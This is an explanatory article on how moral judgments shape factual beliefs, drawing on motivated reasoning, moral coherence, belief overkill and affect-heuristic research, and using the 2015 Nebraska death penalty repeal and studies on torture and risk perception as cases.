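# How moral judgments shape factual beliefs

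## What does it mean for a moral judgment to shape a factual belief?

Moral judgments can influence what people believe about matters of fact. A person who thinks the death penalty is wrong may, partly for that reason, come to believe that it does not prevent murder, and a person who thinks it is just may come to believe that it does. Psychologists study this influence mainly as motivated reasoning and moral coherence. They disagree about how strong it is, what causes it and how often it is a mistake.

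Nebraska's repeal of the death penalty in May 2015 is a convenient case. The legislature voted 32 to 15 to replace execution with life imprisonment without parole, and Governor Pete Ricketts vetoed the bill. Ricketts, a Catholic, told reporters that capital punishment agreed both with the Catholic catechism and with public safety, according to The Huffington Post (2015). The state's Catholic bishops rejected both claims. Their support for repeal rested on "the teaching of our faith and our prudential judgment", in words that Catholic News Agency quoted, and after the veto they said that the death penalty "does not deter crime, nor does it make Nebraska safer", as Christianity Today's *Nebraska Death Penalty Repealed with Outspoken Christian Support* (2015) records. The senators then overrode the veto by 30 votes to 19, with no vote to spare. (Voters restored the penalty in November 2016,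 by 61 percent to 39 on the figures in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Nebraska* page.)

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, opens with this dispute because each side presented its position as both moral and effective. The governor did not say that executions were morally troubling but necessary for Nebraska's safety, and the bishops did not say that repeal was morally required but might lead to more deaths.

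The research on deterrence did not justify certainty on either side in Nebraska in 2015, so that certainty must have come from somewhere else. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) had reviewed the American studies done since 1976. Some concluded that executions save many lives, some that they increase homicides, and some that they have no effect. The relevant question is whether execution deters more than a long prison sentence would, but none of the studies accounted for the severity of prison sentences or had a credible model of how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. The council's committee judged the studies uninformative about whether the death penalty raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect, and added that the lack of evidence favours neither side.

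### Two distinctions

A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, however well established it is. "Executions deter murder" expresses one, although nobody has settled whether it is true. A moral judgment is a judgment that an act is right or wrong, or that a person deserves praise or blame. Political language often combines the two. A campaigner who calls the death penalty a "failed policy" is both making a claim about its results and condemning it.

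The other distinction is between two kinds of moral judgment. People can judge an act by its consequences, so that the death penalty is right if it saves enough lives and wrong if it does not. Or they can judge the act in itself, whatever its consequences, which is an inherent moral evaluation. Philosophers call these approaches consequentialist and deontological. The floor debate had both, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislature overrides Ricketts' veto, abolishes Nebraska's death penalty* (2015). Senator Jim Scheer said that people who commit premeditated murder forfeit mercy. Senator Tanya Cook answered that God's love is the same for everyone on death row. Neither remark depends on the murder rate. Ricketts's complaint that the state had lost "a critical tool" for protecting families does, at least in part. Senator Tommy Garrett's argument falls between the two. He called it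 the greatest of injustices for government to kill an innocent person, which is an inherent evaluation, but it counts against the death penalty only if courts sometimes condemn the innocent.

One simple way to tell the two approaches apart is to ask an opponent of the death penalty whether it would still be wrong if it prevented murders. In a brief on its review, the National Research Council noted that persuasive evidence of deterrence would not change some opponents' minds, and that some supporters do not base their case on deterrence.

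Judging a policy inherently right or wrong therefore implies nothing about whether it works. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that executions save lives but the state must not carry them out, or that murderers deserve death but the policy is a waste of money. The Marshall Project's *How Nebraska Repealed the Death Penalty* (2015) describes lawmakers close to the second position, who favoured capital punishment "philosophically" but gave it up because they believed it had failed. Liu and Ditto's surveys suggest, however, that such mixed views are uncommon.

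### The usual picture and the reverse

On the usual picture of moral reasoning, people reason from facts to moral conclusions. For example, a person learns that executions do not deter crime, believes that killing for no purpose is wrong, and concludes that the death penalty is wrong. The belief about deterrence is a supporting belief, which means that the person's moral view should change if that belief is corrected.

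Senator Colby Coash of Lincoln says that as a college freshman he stood outside a prison during an execution, drinking beer and celebrating with other supporters of the death penalty. In Conservatives Concerned's *The Death Penalty Is a Failed Public Policy*, he says that what he later learned about how the penalty works turned him against it.

Reverse influence is the effect of a moral judgment on a factual belief. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man into the path of a runaway trolley would save several other people. Someone who recoils from pushing him may start to picture his pain more vividly. They may also begin to doubt that his body could stop a trolley. Neither thought follows from the wrongness of pushing him, but both make it easier to refuse. The term "reverse" describes only the direction of the influence, not whether it is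 irrational.

### Wanting a conclusion

Any account of reverse influence has to explain why a moral judgment that does not bear on deterrence would change a belief about deterrence. One possible explanation is that people want the belief to be true. Most later work on this idea builds on Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. "Motivated reasoning" now usually means reasoning in which the directional goal dominates.

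Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid a wrong answer without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them they will have to justify their judgments. People then think harder and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But the extra effort does not always help. In one experiment Kunda reviews, information with no diagnostic value influenced people who expected to justify themselves more than it influenced others.

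A person can strongly want to be right and also strongly want one particular answer, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) stress in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda interprets a dating experiment this way. People watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, which suggests they wanted to be accurate, but they also liked that person best.

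Directional goals do not let people believe whatever they please, and this limit is the part of Kunda's account that matters most for moral disputes. People try to build a case that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and they accept the welcome conclusion only if they can. The bias enters through their search for evidence. In one study, subjects led to think introversion desirable recalled their own introverted behaviour faster than subjects led to think extraversion desirable. But extraverts who heard that introversion was the better trait lowered their ratings of their own extraversion only slightly, and still rated themselves well above introverts. People feel objective because they do not notice that they have searched selectively.

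On this account, a Nebraskan who wanted the death penalty to be useless could not simply decide that it was, but she could think of Omaha's murder rate, the years of appeals and the studies that found no effect. Her neighbour could think of different cases and studies. The research that the National Research Council reviewed is contradictory enough for both of them to find support in it.

Kunda also reports the most damaging objection to this idea. Critics in the 1970s argued that people might reach conclusions they like because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, and not because they want them to be true. Kunda thought the critics were wrong about at least the experiments in which people change an attitude after acting against it, because that change depends on emotional arousal. But her reply doesn't show that the objection fails for moral disputes. For example,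 someone who opposes executions may expect them to accomplish little because they also think, for unrelated reasons, that governments do most things badly.

### Making beliefs fit

Coherence models offer a different mechanism, which doesn't require any particular conclusion to be attractive beforehand. They descend from mid-twentieth-century consistency theories, especially Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people find conflict among their beliefs and actions unpleasant and change something to relieve it. Simon and Holyoak write in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (2002) that the early theories never produced a general account of how people form attitudes, and that psychologists later revived their principles as network models. Holyoak and Simon (1999) trace the computational side to a 1981 model of reading, in which letters help identify a word while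 the word helps identify an unclear letter.

A network of this kind treats each belief, feeling or goal as a point with a level of acceptance. Positive links join points that fit together, and negative links join points that clash. Each point gets some support from outside the network, such as evidence or a gut reaction, and some from its neighbours. The points keep adjusting to one another's levels until the levels stop changing. Since every link works in both directions, no belief is purely a premise or a conclusion.

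Three beliefs are enough to show the effect. Let W be "executions are wrong in themselves", D "executions deter murder" and C "courts condemn innocent people", each on a scale from −1 (firm rejection) to +1 (firm acceptance). W clashes with D and fits with C; D and C have no link. Let each belief settle at its outside support (w, d or c) plus half the pull of its neighbours:

W = w + ½(C − D)

D = d − ½W

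C = c + ½W

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person starts with no moral view (w = 0) and mild evidence for both factual beliefs (d = c = 0.2). The pulls on W cancel, so nothing changes. She then reads an essay that argues only that killing is wrong in itself. This raises w, and therefore W, to 0.2, so D drops to 0.1 and C rises to 0.3. Those changes raise W to 0.3, which moves D to 0.05 and C to 0.35. Each round of changes is smaller than the last, and the network settles at the values in the middle column below. The last column shows what happens if she instead reads a study against deterrence that lowers d from 0.2 to −0.2 and leaves w at 0.

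| Belief | Start | After the moral essay | After the deterrence study |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: wrong in themselves | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: deter murder | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| C: courts condemn innocents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The essay contained no facts, yet it eliminated her belief in deterrence and doubled her belief in judicial error. Her moral view became twice as strong as the essay alone had made it, because her changed factual beliefs now support it. The study also made her more suspicious of the courts, although it did not discuss them.

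W and D are not logically linked, since an inherent evaluation is by definition independent of consequences. Liu and colleagues point out that later coherence theorists count evaluative fit as well as logical fit, so a belief that an act is bad fits with a belief that its results are bad. They also expect people in moral cases to adjust their factual beliefs more than their moral judgments, because gut reactions are harder to change than estimates of costs and benefits. They use "moral coherence" to mean both the fit between moral judgments and factual beliefs and the pressure to increase that fit.

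The spread to unrelated beliefs has some experimental support outside morality. Simon and colleagues (2004) describe an experiment by Holyoak and Simon that varied the information bearing on a single inference in a decision. More people decided for the side that the information favoured, and all their other inferences shifted the same way, including unrelated ones. Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, had people judge a complicated legal case and found that their evaluations of the evidence shifted to support the verdict they were approaching. The shifts were similar among people with different attitudes, and people who changed their preferred verdict came to see the facts in line with the new one. These results are hard to explain if a prior wish drives all such distortion. But a moral conviction may behave differently from a tentative verdict in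 a stranger's case.

### One correlation, four explanations

Suppose a pollster asks 100 Nebraskans whether the death penalty is wrong and whether it deters murder, and forty say that it is wrong and does not deter, while forty say that it is not wrong and does deter. The remaining twenty split evenly between the two mixed positions. The correlation between the answers is strong, at 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It could have arisen in at least four different ways.

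Factual beliefs may shape moral judgments. Suppose fifty people come to doubt, through reading or experience, that the death penalty deters crime, and forty of them conclude that it is wrong. Of fifty others who still believe it deters crime, only ten think it is wrong. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to their own surveys, since their respondents may simply be good consequentialists who judge the penalty by its effects.

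Moral judgments may cause factual beliefs. For example, in a group of 100 people, fifty might find executions abhorrent, and forty of those fifty might then come to believe that executions do not work, compared with ten of the other fifty. A poll would produce the same counts if the factual beliefs had come first and shaped the moral judgments.

It is also possible that something else drives both beliefs and neither affects the other. If the 100 people belong to two parties of equal size, and each person independently follows the party line on each question about 89 percent of the time, the expected counts are again forty, forty, ten and ten. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss political identity as one of the "attitude roots" that may underlie a person's views on subjects as different as gun control and climate policy. Party cannot fully explain what happened in Nebraska, where conservative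 senators supplied the votes for repeal, and Ricketts and his bishops disagreed despite sharing a church, but two such exceptions are compatible with a strong tendency across a population.

Finally, each belief may shape the other, as in the three-belief network. Eighty people have settled into one of the two consistent positions. Some were first persuaded by an argument about justice and others by a statistic. The remaining twenty have not settled into either position.

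Asking people which belief came first would help only a little. Coash may remember the order correctly, but people in the experiments Kunda reviews misreported even how often they had recently brushed their teeth after being led to change their view of whether brushing was healthy. A better method is to change one belief and see whether the other changes too, as Liu and Ditto did with essays on the morality of capital punishment. Even a clean result would show only that one belief can influence the other, not how many of the eighty consistent Nebraskans became consistent that way.

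## Do people who condemn an act also believe that it does not work?

On most issues psychologists have surveyed, people who condemn an act also believe that it does not work. The best-known evidence comes from three studies that Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto of the University of California, Irvine, published in 2013 as *What Dilemma? Moral Evaluation Shapes Factual Belief*. They measured both moral and factual beliefs in two of the studies, and in the other they tried to change people's moral beliefs with essays.

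In Study 1, Liu and colleagues used artificial cases, including the footbridge dilemma. People who thought it inherently wrong to sacrifice the large man gave him a lower chance of stopping the trolley, and expected him to suffer more pain, than people who thought pushing him acceptable. Doubting that a man's body could stop a trolley is a good reason not to push him, so the estimates of success may only reflect people reasoning from facts to a verdict. The estimates of pain are harder to explain that way, because how much the man suffers should matter little when several lives are at stake. But a person who vividly imagines his death might object to pushing him for that reason, in which case the belief about pain would still come before the moral judgment.

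Study 2 turned to real policies. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, 1,567 visitors to yourmorals.org, a website of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, considered four policies in random order. Conservatives generally find two of these acceptable (capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists) and liberals the other two (embryonic stem cell research and promoting condoms in sex education). For each policy, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how morally wrong they thought it was, and how wrong they would think it even if it had proved effective. They then answered questions about its likely costs and benefits.

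The "even if" questions are meant to isolate inherent moral evaluation. The table gives their substance, along with one of the costs that respondents estimated for each policy, from the accounts by Liu and colleagues, by Pacific Standard and by Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012), in *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*

| Policy | Morally wrong even if it ... | One possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment | prevents violent crime | courts convict innocent people |
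| Forceful interrogation | produces valid intelligence | suspects suffer permanent physical damage |
| Stem cell research | leads to medical breakthroughs | women become pregnant for profit |
| Condom education | prevents pregnancy and disease | teenagers have more sex |

For all four policies, the more firmly people said that the policy was wrong even if it worked, the less they expected it to work and the more harm they expected it to do. For example, people who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease were more likely to doubt that condoms prevent either.

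Liu and colleagues call the relation strong and consistent and say they have since found it for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage. The more people thought same-sex marriage inherently right, the more they expected it to bring economic benefits and the less they expected it to open a legal path to polygamy.

However, mixed views may not be as rare as Liu and colleagues suggest. In the imaginary poll of 100 Nebraskans, a fifth of the respondents had mixed views even though the correlation was 0.6.

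Liu and Ditto did not assign anyone a moral view in either study, so their correlational data cannot establish that moral judgments produced the factual beliefs. Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) note that in any rational model the influence would run from beliefs to values. Measuring beliefs more than once can provide somewhat stronger evidence. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, found that people who began with similar views re-evaluated their beliefs and attitudes to support the judgment they made, a result that different starting beliefs cannot easily explain.

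### Whose beliefs fit together most closely?

In Study 2, the link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger among people with strong moral convictions, among people who considered themselves well informed, and among conservatives.

A coherence model predicts the effect of moral conviction, since a firmer judgment should influence related beliefs more. The usual view, that factual beliefs shape moral judgments, also predicts it, because a person who is sure that a policy does great harm has good reason to feel strongly about it.

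The effect of self-rated knowledge is ambiguous too. Perhaps people who have read about an issue base their moral views on what they have read. But Liu and Ditto measured how informed their respondents believed they were, and people can be wrong about that. Pacific Standard nonetheless takes those who rated themselves well informed to be the political and media elite. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments without making them more accurate. Their confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a belief they strongly moralized. Some of the self-described experts on yourmorals.org may therefore have been reporting the strength of their convictions.

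Careful reasoners may be more prone to this kind of bias, according to a post on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people fit their beliefs about risk to their group's values. Cost-benefit arguments usually depend on disputed evidence, and people who are good at handling evidence are also good at interpreting it the way they would like. The group's research on climate change found larger cultural divisions among people who understood science better.

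The difference between conservatives and liberals was small. The same post quotes Liu and Ditto's caution about the "modest size of these interaction effects" and their finding that the link was also significant among liberals. The post's author thinks the wider evidence favours symmetry between the two sides, and this one result does little to change that view. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* (Washburn, 2017) likewise concluded that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny science that conflicts with their attitudes.

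The respondents chose to visit a website about their own morality, so they probably care more about moral questions than most people do, and may think they know more about them. If so, the survey overrepresented people with strong convictions and high self-rated knowledge, in whom the link is strongest, and the correlations are probably weaker in the general public.

### Can people set consequences aside when asked?

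Study 2 depends on people answering the "even if" questions as written, and there are reasons to doubt that they all did.

Each question stipulates a benefit of the act but leaves its costs open. A consequentialist who believes that condom lessons encourage teenage sex can consistently call the lessons wrong even if they prevent pregnancy and disease. An opponent of capital punishment can call it wrong, even if it prevents murder, on the grounds that courts sometimes convict the innocent. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would therefore produce a link between these answers and the costs people expect. The link with expected benefits is better evidence of something other than cost-benefit reasoning, because people are told to take the benefit for granted.

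People may not accept a question's premise that an act would work. In the usual version of the footbridge dilemma, pushing the man is certain to stop the trolley, but people in Study 1 disagreed about whether it would. Similarly, someone who believes harsh interrogation yields only lies may ignore the words "even if it produced valid intelligence" and give their overall opinion of harsh interrogation.

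A few such answers can create a sizeable correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people split evenly on whether interrogation works, and that half of each group think it inherently wrong, so the true correlation is zero. Now suppose that twenty of them give their overall verdict instead. Ten of the twenty-five who think interrogation useless but not inherently wrong say that it is wrong, and ten of the twenty-five who think it effective but inherently wrong say that it is acceptable. The survey would then show a correlation of 0.4 between calling interrogation inherently wrong and thinking it useless.

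People may also adopt a principle because it suits the case they are judging. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues in which people chose whether to sacrifice one man to save 100. In one version, the man was Black and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was white and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the white man. Those who spared the Black man said that killing a person is never justified, but liberals who read the other version tended to reject that principle. Conservatives treated the two versions more alike, but in another study they excused civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did. So a respondent who says a policy is wrong regardless of its results may abandon that principle in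 the next case.

Answers of this kind probably explain some of the correlation, but are unlikely to explain all of it, because Liu and Ditto's essays changed beliefs about deterrence even though they argued only about inherent morality.

### Does torture work?

Ames and Lee (2015), in *Tortured beliefs*, studied the same link in opinions about torture. They asked hundreds of Americans to read a story about a foiled al-Qaeda attack, in which investigators had obtained some information by coercion and some without it. According to PR Newswire's *American torture supporters are often biased to believe torture works*, people who already supported torture were twice as likely as opponents to rate the coerced information as more important.

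Both groups read the same story, so different evidence about the case cannot explain why their answers differed. But their prior beliefs may have differed. Someone who thinks that torture usually extracts the truth would reasonably give it more credit when the facts are unclear. The experiment therefore shows how a belief that torture works can survive an inconclusive case, but not how people came to hold that belief.

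In *How Moral Disengagement and Individual Differences Relate to Community Sentiment*, Miller and Perez (2019) had 582 students at a university in the western United States read descriptions of waterboarding, dousing a naked suspect with cold water in a cold cell, and making a suspect stand for 40 hours without sleep. They asked the students directly how effective and how justified the techniques were. Students who thought the techniques more effective also thought them more justified.

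Both beliefs were also more common among students who were religious fundamentalists, who believed that people generally get what they deserve, or who were more willing to excuse harm to terror suspects. Any of these traits could produce both beliefs without either belief affecting the other.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the students in this survey gave waterboarding an average rating of 3.05 for effectiveness and 2.72 for justification, and they gave the cold cell the same average ratings. On average, they were neutral about whether these techniques work and leaned against using them. At least some students must therefore have thought the techniques more effective than justified, which leaves some room for moral conflict.

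With torture, beliefs about effectiveness may mainly influence approval, rather than the other way around. Houck, McFarland and colleagues examined this direction of influence in six studies in *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action*. They found that people talk more about effectiveness when discussing torture than when discussing other kinds of harm, and that they rely more on effectiveness than on inherent morality to explain their views. This fits the usual picture of moral reasoning. But the reasons people give may be rationalizations, meaning that they would hold the same views without them.

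The clearest exception to Liu and Ditto's pattern also concerns torture. *Persuasive and unpersuasive critiques of torture* presents two surveys of American adults, most of whom believed that torture quickly and effectively extracts information from detainees who know about terror attacks. Telling them that the information might be fragmentary or outdated did not persuade them, but telling them that torture often takes weeks or months lowered support by 14 percent in one survey and 30 percent in the other. They rejected prolonged torture, but not because they had come to think it ineffective. Evidently, many people can object to torture and still believe that it works, at least during a survey.

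### Belief overkill

Among Liu and Ditto's respondents, people who condemned a policy tended to expect both fewer benefits and greater costs from it. In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, Baron calls this tendency to make every argument support a favoured conclusion "belief overkill".

The term comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1976 used the debate over banning nuclear tests as an example. Supporters of a ban believed that testing endangered health, would not lead to much better weapons, and increased international tension. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points. The health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military value, so there is no obvious reason why a person's view on one should predict their view on the other. Baron finds the same pattern in a 1983 study by Ellsworth and Ross, in which people who thought the death penalty inherently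 immoral also thought that it did not deter crime.

Jervis's example suggests an answer to the objection that people are simply good consequentialists. If people reached a verdict by adding up independent considerations, each consideration would correlate with the verdict but not with the others. With two equally important considerations, each would correlate with the verdict at about 0.7 and with the other at zero. Correlations among unrelated beliefs therefore need another explanation. The verdict may influence the beliefs, but people who trust the same politicians may also pick up all three beliefs from them.

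In the American National Election Study data that Baron uses, opposition to abortion had almost no correlation with conservative answers on jobs in 1972 (−0.03), but a small positive one in 2004 (0.12). Its correlation with Republican affiliation rose from −0.05 to 0.19. Baron suggests that opposition to abortion drew some voters to the Republican Party, and that they then adopted its economic positions. But the surveys were 32 years apart, and the change may instead have come from new voters or from what party leaders were telling people.

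Baron's experiment is more informative. Shortly after the 2004 election, 171 people each judged 36 pairs of hypothetical candidates. In a typical pair, one candidate favoured both a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage and higher taxes on large incomes, and the other opposed both. Participants said which candidate they preferred, and then which candidate each of the two positions favoured. Every position appeared six times, paired with different positions, so Baron could compare a person's rating of the tax position on one page with their views of the accompanying moral position on other pages.

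The effect was real but small. When people's attitude to the moral position was one point more favourable, they rated the non-moral position 0.094 points higher on a five-point scale. In the other direction the effect was only 0.011 points, on the border of statistical significance. People occasionally reversed themselves, counting in a candidate's favour a position they had held against others. Reversals in either direction made up less than 6 percent of judgments, but when people strongly favoured a candidate, 83 percent of the reversals helped that candidate.

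On about a third of the pages, people said that one position favoured one candidate and the other favoured the rival. Baron thinks this is low because he built every pair from positions that the two parties kept apart. But a voter who opposed same-sex marriage and wanted higher taxes on the rich would have seen no conflict in the example above. Some people never reported a conflict and others reported one on every page, and Baron says that many participants showed no belief overkill. He also asked how attractive a position was, not whether a factual claim was true, so his results are only indirect evidence about factual beliefs.

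### From moral convictions to rival sets of facts

Ringel and colleagues include reverse influence in a broader explanation of why American liberals and conservatives disagree about facts. The process begins with moralization, in which people come to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong. Smoking, for instance, was once largely a matter of taste in the United States, and disgust seems to have helped turn it into a moral issue. Studies that follow people over time suggest that strong emotions make them moralize an issue more, which then strengthens the emotions. Politicians can encourage moralization by presenting a policy as a matter of sacred principle instead of costs and benefits.

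The next step is factualization, in which people construct justifications that make a moral view feel factual. They may appeal to a general principle, such as a ban on killing, or to favourable estimates of costs and benefits. Liu and Ditto's findings belong to this step. Finally, in socialization, people seek out friends, groups and news sources that share their views and reinforce the beliefs they already find morally comfortable.

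The account is plausible, and it explains why disagreements about facts so often follow party lines. In a 2017 poll that Ringel and colleagues cite, 92 percent of Democrats but only 52 percent of Republicans said there was solid evidence of global warming. But socialization could produce such a gap without the other two steps if people take both their moral views and their factual beliefs from the news channels they trust.

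## Why do people judge risky things to have few benefits?

A similar pattern appears in judgments about technologies and everyday activities, most of which have little to do with morality. People tend to see the things they judge most dangerous as the least useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) report in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people usually rate smoking, alcohol and food additives high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays low in risk and high in benefit.

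This is puzzling because a thing's risks and benefits are often unrelated. The fun of roller blading, for example, has little to do with its main risk, which is colliding with a car. If anything, riskier things should have more benefits. Useful things can be dangerous or safe, but people rarely tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless, and governments tend to ban them. Finucane and colleagues therefore expect a positive correlation in the world, although they do not measure it. *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* (Sokolowska and Sleboda, 2015) also describes the real correlation as positive and the perceived one as negative.

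### One feeling, two answers

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the negative relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on how people felt about an activity overall. People who liked it tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. To explain this, Finucane and colleagues proposed that people use an "affect heuristic", judging a thing's risks and benefits from their overall good or bad feeling ("affect") about it.

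Suppose someone is asked how risky nuclear power is. They may picture Chernobyl or a cooling tower, and each image carries some good or bad feeling. Answering from the overall feeling is quicker than weighing accident rates. When asked about benefits next, they answer from the same feeling. The feeling links their judgments of risk and benefit, just as the moral view W linked two factual beliefs with no direct link in the three-belief network described earlier.

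Alhakami and Slovic's result had another possible explanation, however. People asked how risky something is may take its benefits into account in their answer. A person who thinks that X-rays are somewhat dangerous but save many lives might call the risk low. Such "net" answers would produce a negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit even if feelings played no part.

In their first study, Finucane and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by hurrying people. Weighing risks against benefits takes time, so people in a hurry should do less of it and rely more on their feelings. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. For 28 of them, an on-screen clock ran out after 5.2 seconds per item, which reduced the time they took by only about a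 fifth.

The correlation between the items' average risk and average benefit was −0.80 for the hurried students and −0.75 for the others, so time pressure made little difference on this measure. It made a larger difference when Finucane and colleagues compared people instead of items.

### Comparing things and comparing people

In the invented example below, three people rate the risk and benefit of three things from 1 to 7. Each cell lists risk first, then benefit.

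| | Cigarettes | Cars | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Ben | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Carla | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |

In each row, benefit rises as risk falls, so the correlation across things is −1 for each person and for the group's averages. In each column, benefit rises with risk, so the correlation across people is +1. This is because some people give higher numbers to everything, as Carla does compared with Ana, even though she is no fonder of cars and no more afraid of them.

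The correlation across things may only reflect shared, and possibly correct, beliefs about things like cigarettes and vaccines. The affect heuristic also predicts a negative correlation across people, because someone who likes cars more than her neighbour does should think they are safer and more useful. The correlation across people is the closer parallel to Liu and Ditto's survey, which compared different people's beliefs about the same policy.

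Among the unhurried Australian students, the correlation across people averaged only −0.12, and for about half the items it was within 0.1 of zero. Among the hurried students it averaged −0.37. The change was greatest for alcohol, from 0.07 to −0.71. Finucane and colleagues also calculated each student's own correlation across 21 of the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were so extreme. These correlations averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the unhurried ones, a difference on the border of statistical significance even in a one-sided test. With so few students the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern was much weaker among people who had time to think than one would expect from the correlation of −0.75.

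Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues' (2020) *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, a Swedish study, tested whether risk and benefit ratings are negatively correlated only because the same people give both. One group of young adults rated 64 activities for risk, a second rated them for benefit, and a third rated them for both, with 575 people in the final analysis. The correlation between the first group's average risk ratings and the second group's average benefit ratings was −0.86, compared with −0.85 in the group that rated both.

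Skagerlund and colleagues conclude that the affect heuristic is robust. Their result does show that the relation can arise without people adjusting one answer to fit the other, since nobody in the first two groups gave both. But it is a correlation across things, and the list of things was unusual, with taking cocaine, taking ecstasy and shoplifting alongside reading and drinking water. The argument that risk and benefit go together in the world depends on societies getting rid of things that are dangerous and useless, and this list included some things of that kind. Perfectly accurate raters might therefore have produced a strong negative correlation too.

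### Changing one belief at a time

Finucane and colleagues' second study is better evidence, because they changed people's beliefs about one attribute and measured the effect on beliefs about the other. Students at the University of Oregon (213 by one count in the article, 219 by another) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student was randomly assigned to read about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits for all three technologies. The researchers told students that the technologies also had benefits (or risks) that the texts would not cover.

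For example, the low-risk text about nuclear power described federal regulators at every plant and stated that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Readers lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss the benefits of nuclear power.

The texts were assigned at random, so people who already liked nuclear power were about as likely to read one as another. Readers' politics, knowledge and previous feelings therefore cannot explain why the groups changed in different directions.

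The effect often did not appear. Across 657 pairs of ratings, the text moved the rating of the attribute it described in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the rating of the other attribute moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this study with much larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. They recruited 806 Americans and 1,008 Britons and analysed 776 from each country, after applying their exclusion rules and dropping an extra British condition that could not test the effect. They used the same texts and technologies as the original study. The table shows the average change in people's ratings of the attribute that the text left out.

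| Text describes | Attribute left out | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four texts had the predicted effect. For each sample, Efendic and colleagues also calculated the correlation between changes in the attribute described and changes in the one left out. It was −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the Britons, compared with −0.75 in the original study. Each of the new correlations comes from only twelve points, one for each combination of text and technology. They show how consistently the averages moved in opposite directions, while the table better shows how far they moved.

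Readers of the low-benefit text accepted that the technologies were less useful than they had thought, but they did not judge them riskier. The only two exceptions in the original study had also involved low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not be unpleasant enough to change how people feel, whereas news about danger is. They also suggest that people may know, at least vaguely, that useless things are rarely dangerous.

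The low-benefit text's apparent failure to raise perceived risk may be partly an artefact, because neither study had a group that read a neutral text. People might rate risks slightly lower the second time whatever they have read, and this could have hidden a small increase caused by the low-benefit text. Risk ratings did fall about half a point less after the low-benefit text than after the high-benefit one.

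### Feeling or inference?

Both teams showed that information about a technology's risks changes beliefs about its benefits, and vice versa. They did not measure how people felt about the technologies before and after reading, so they did not show that the effect works through feelings. Efendic and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this, and Finucane and colleagues accept that people may also have used other strategies.

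The results of Finucane and colleagues' second study count against the alternative they had in mind, in which a reader sees that safety has no bearing on usefulness and so doesn't change her rating of benefits after reading about risk. But a reader who knows little about food preservatives still has to rate their benefits, and may reasonably infer them from what she has just read about risk.

What she should infer depends on her beliefs about the world. She might reason that if preservatives are dangerous and still legal, they must be very useful. The high-risk text should then have raised her benefit rating, but people's ratings fell by a full point. Or she might reason that an industry competent enough to prevent accidents is probably also good at producing what it sells. This reasoning would produce the observed result even if feelings played no part. The "net" explanation also remains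 possible, because a technology whose risks turn out to be small is more beneficial on balance. Efendic and colleagues add that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Memory is another possible explanation. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, asked 143 Americans about eleven causes of death, such as stomach cancer and car accidents. For each cause, participants tried to recall either two or eight people they knew of who had died that way, and sometimes also saw an upsetting photograph. Asking for eight deaths instead of two raised their estimates of how many Americans die from the cause, and had a stronger effect than the photographs.

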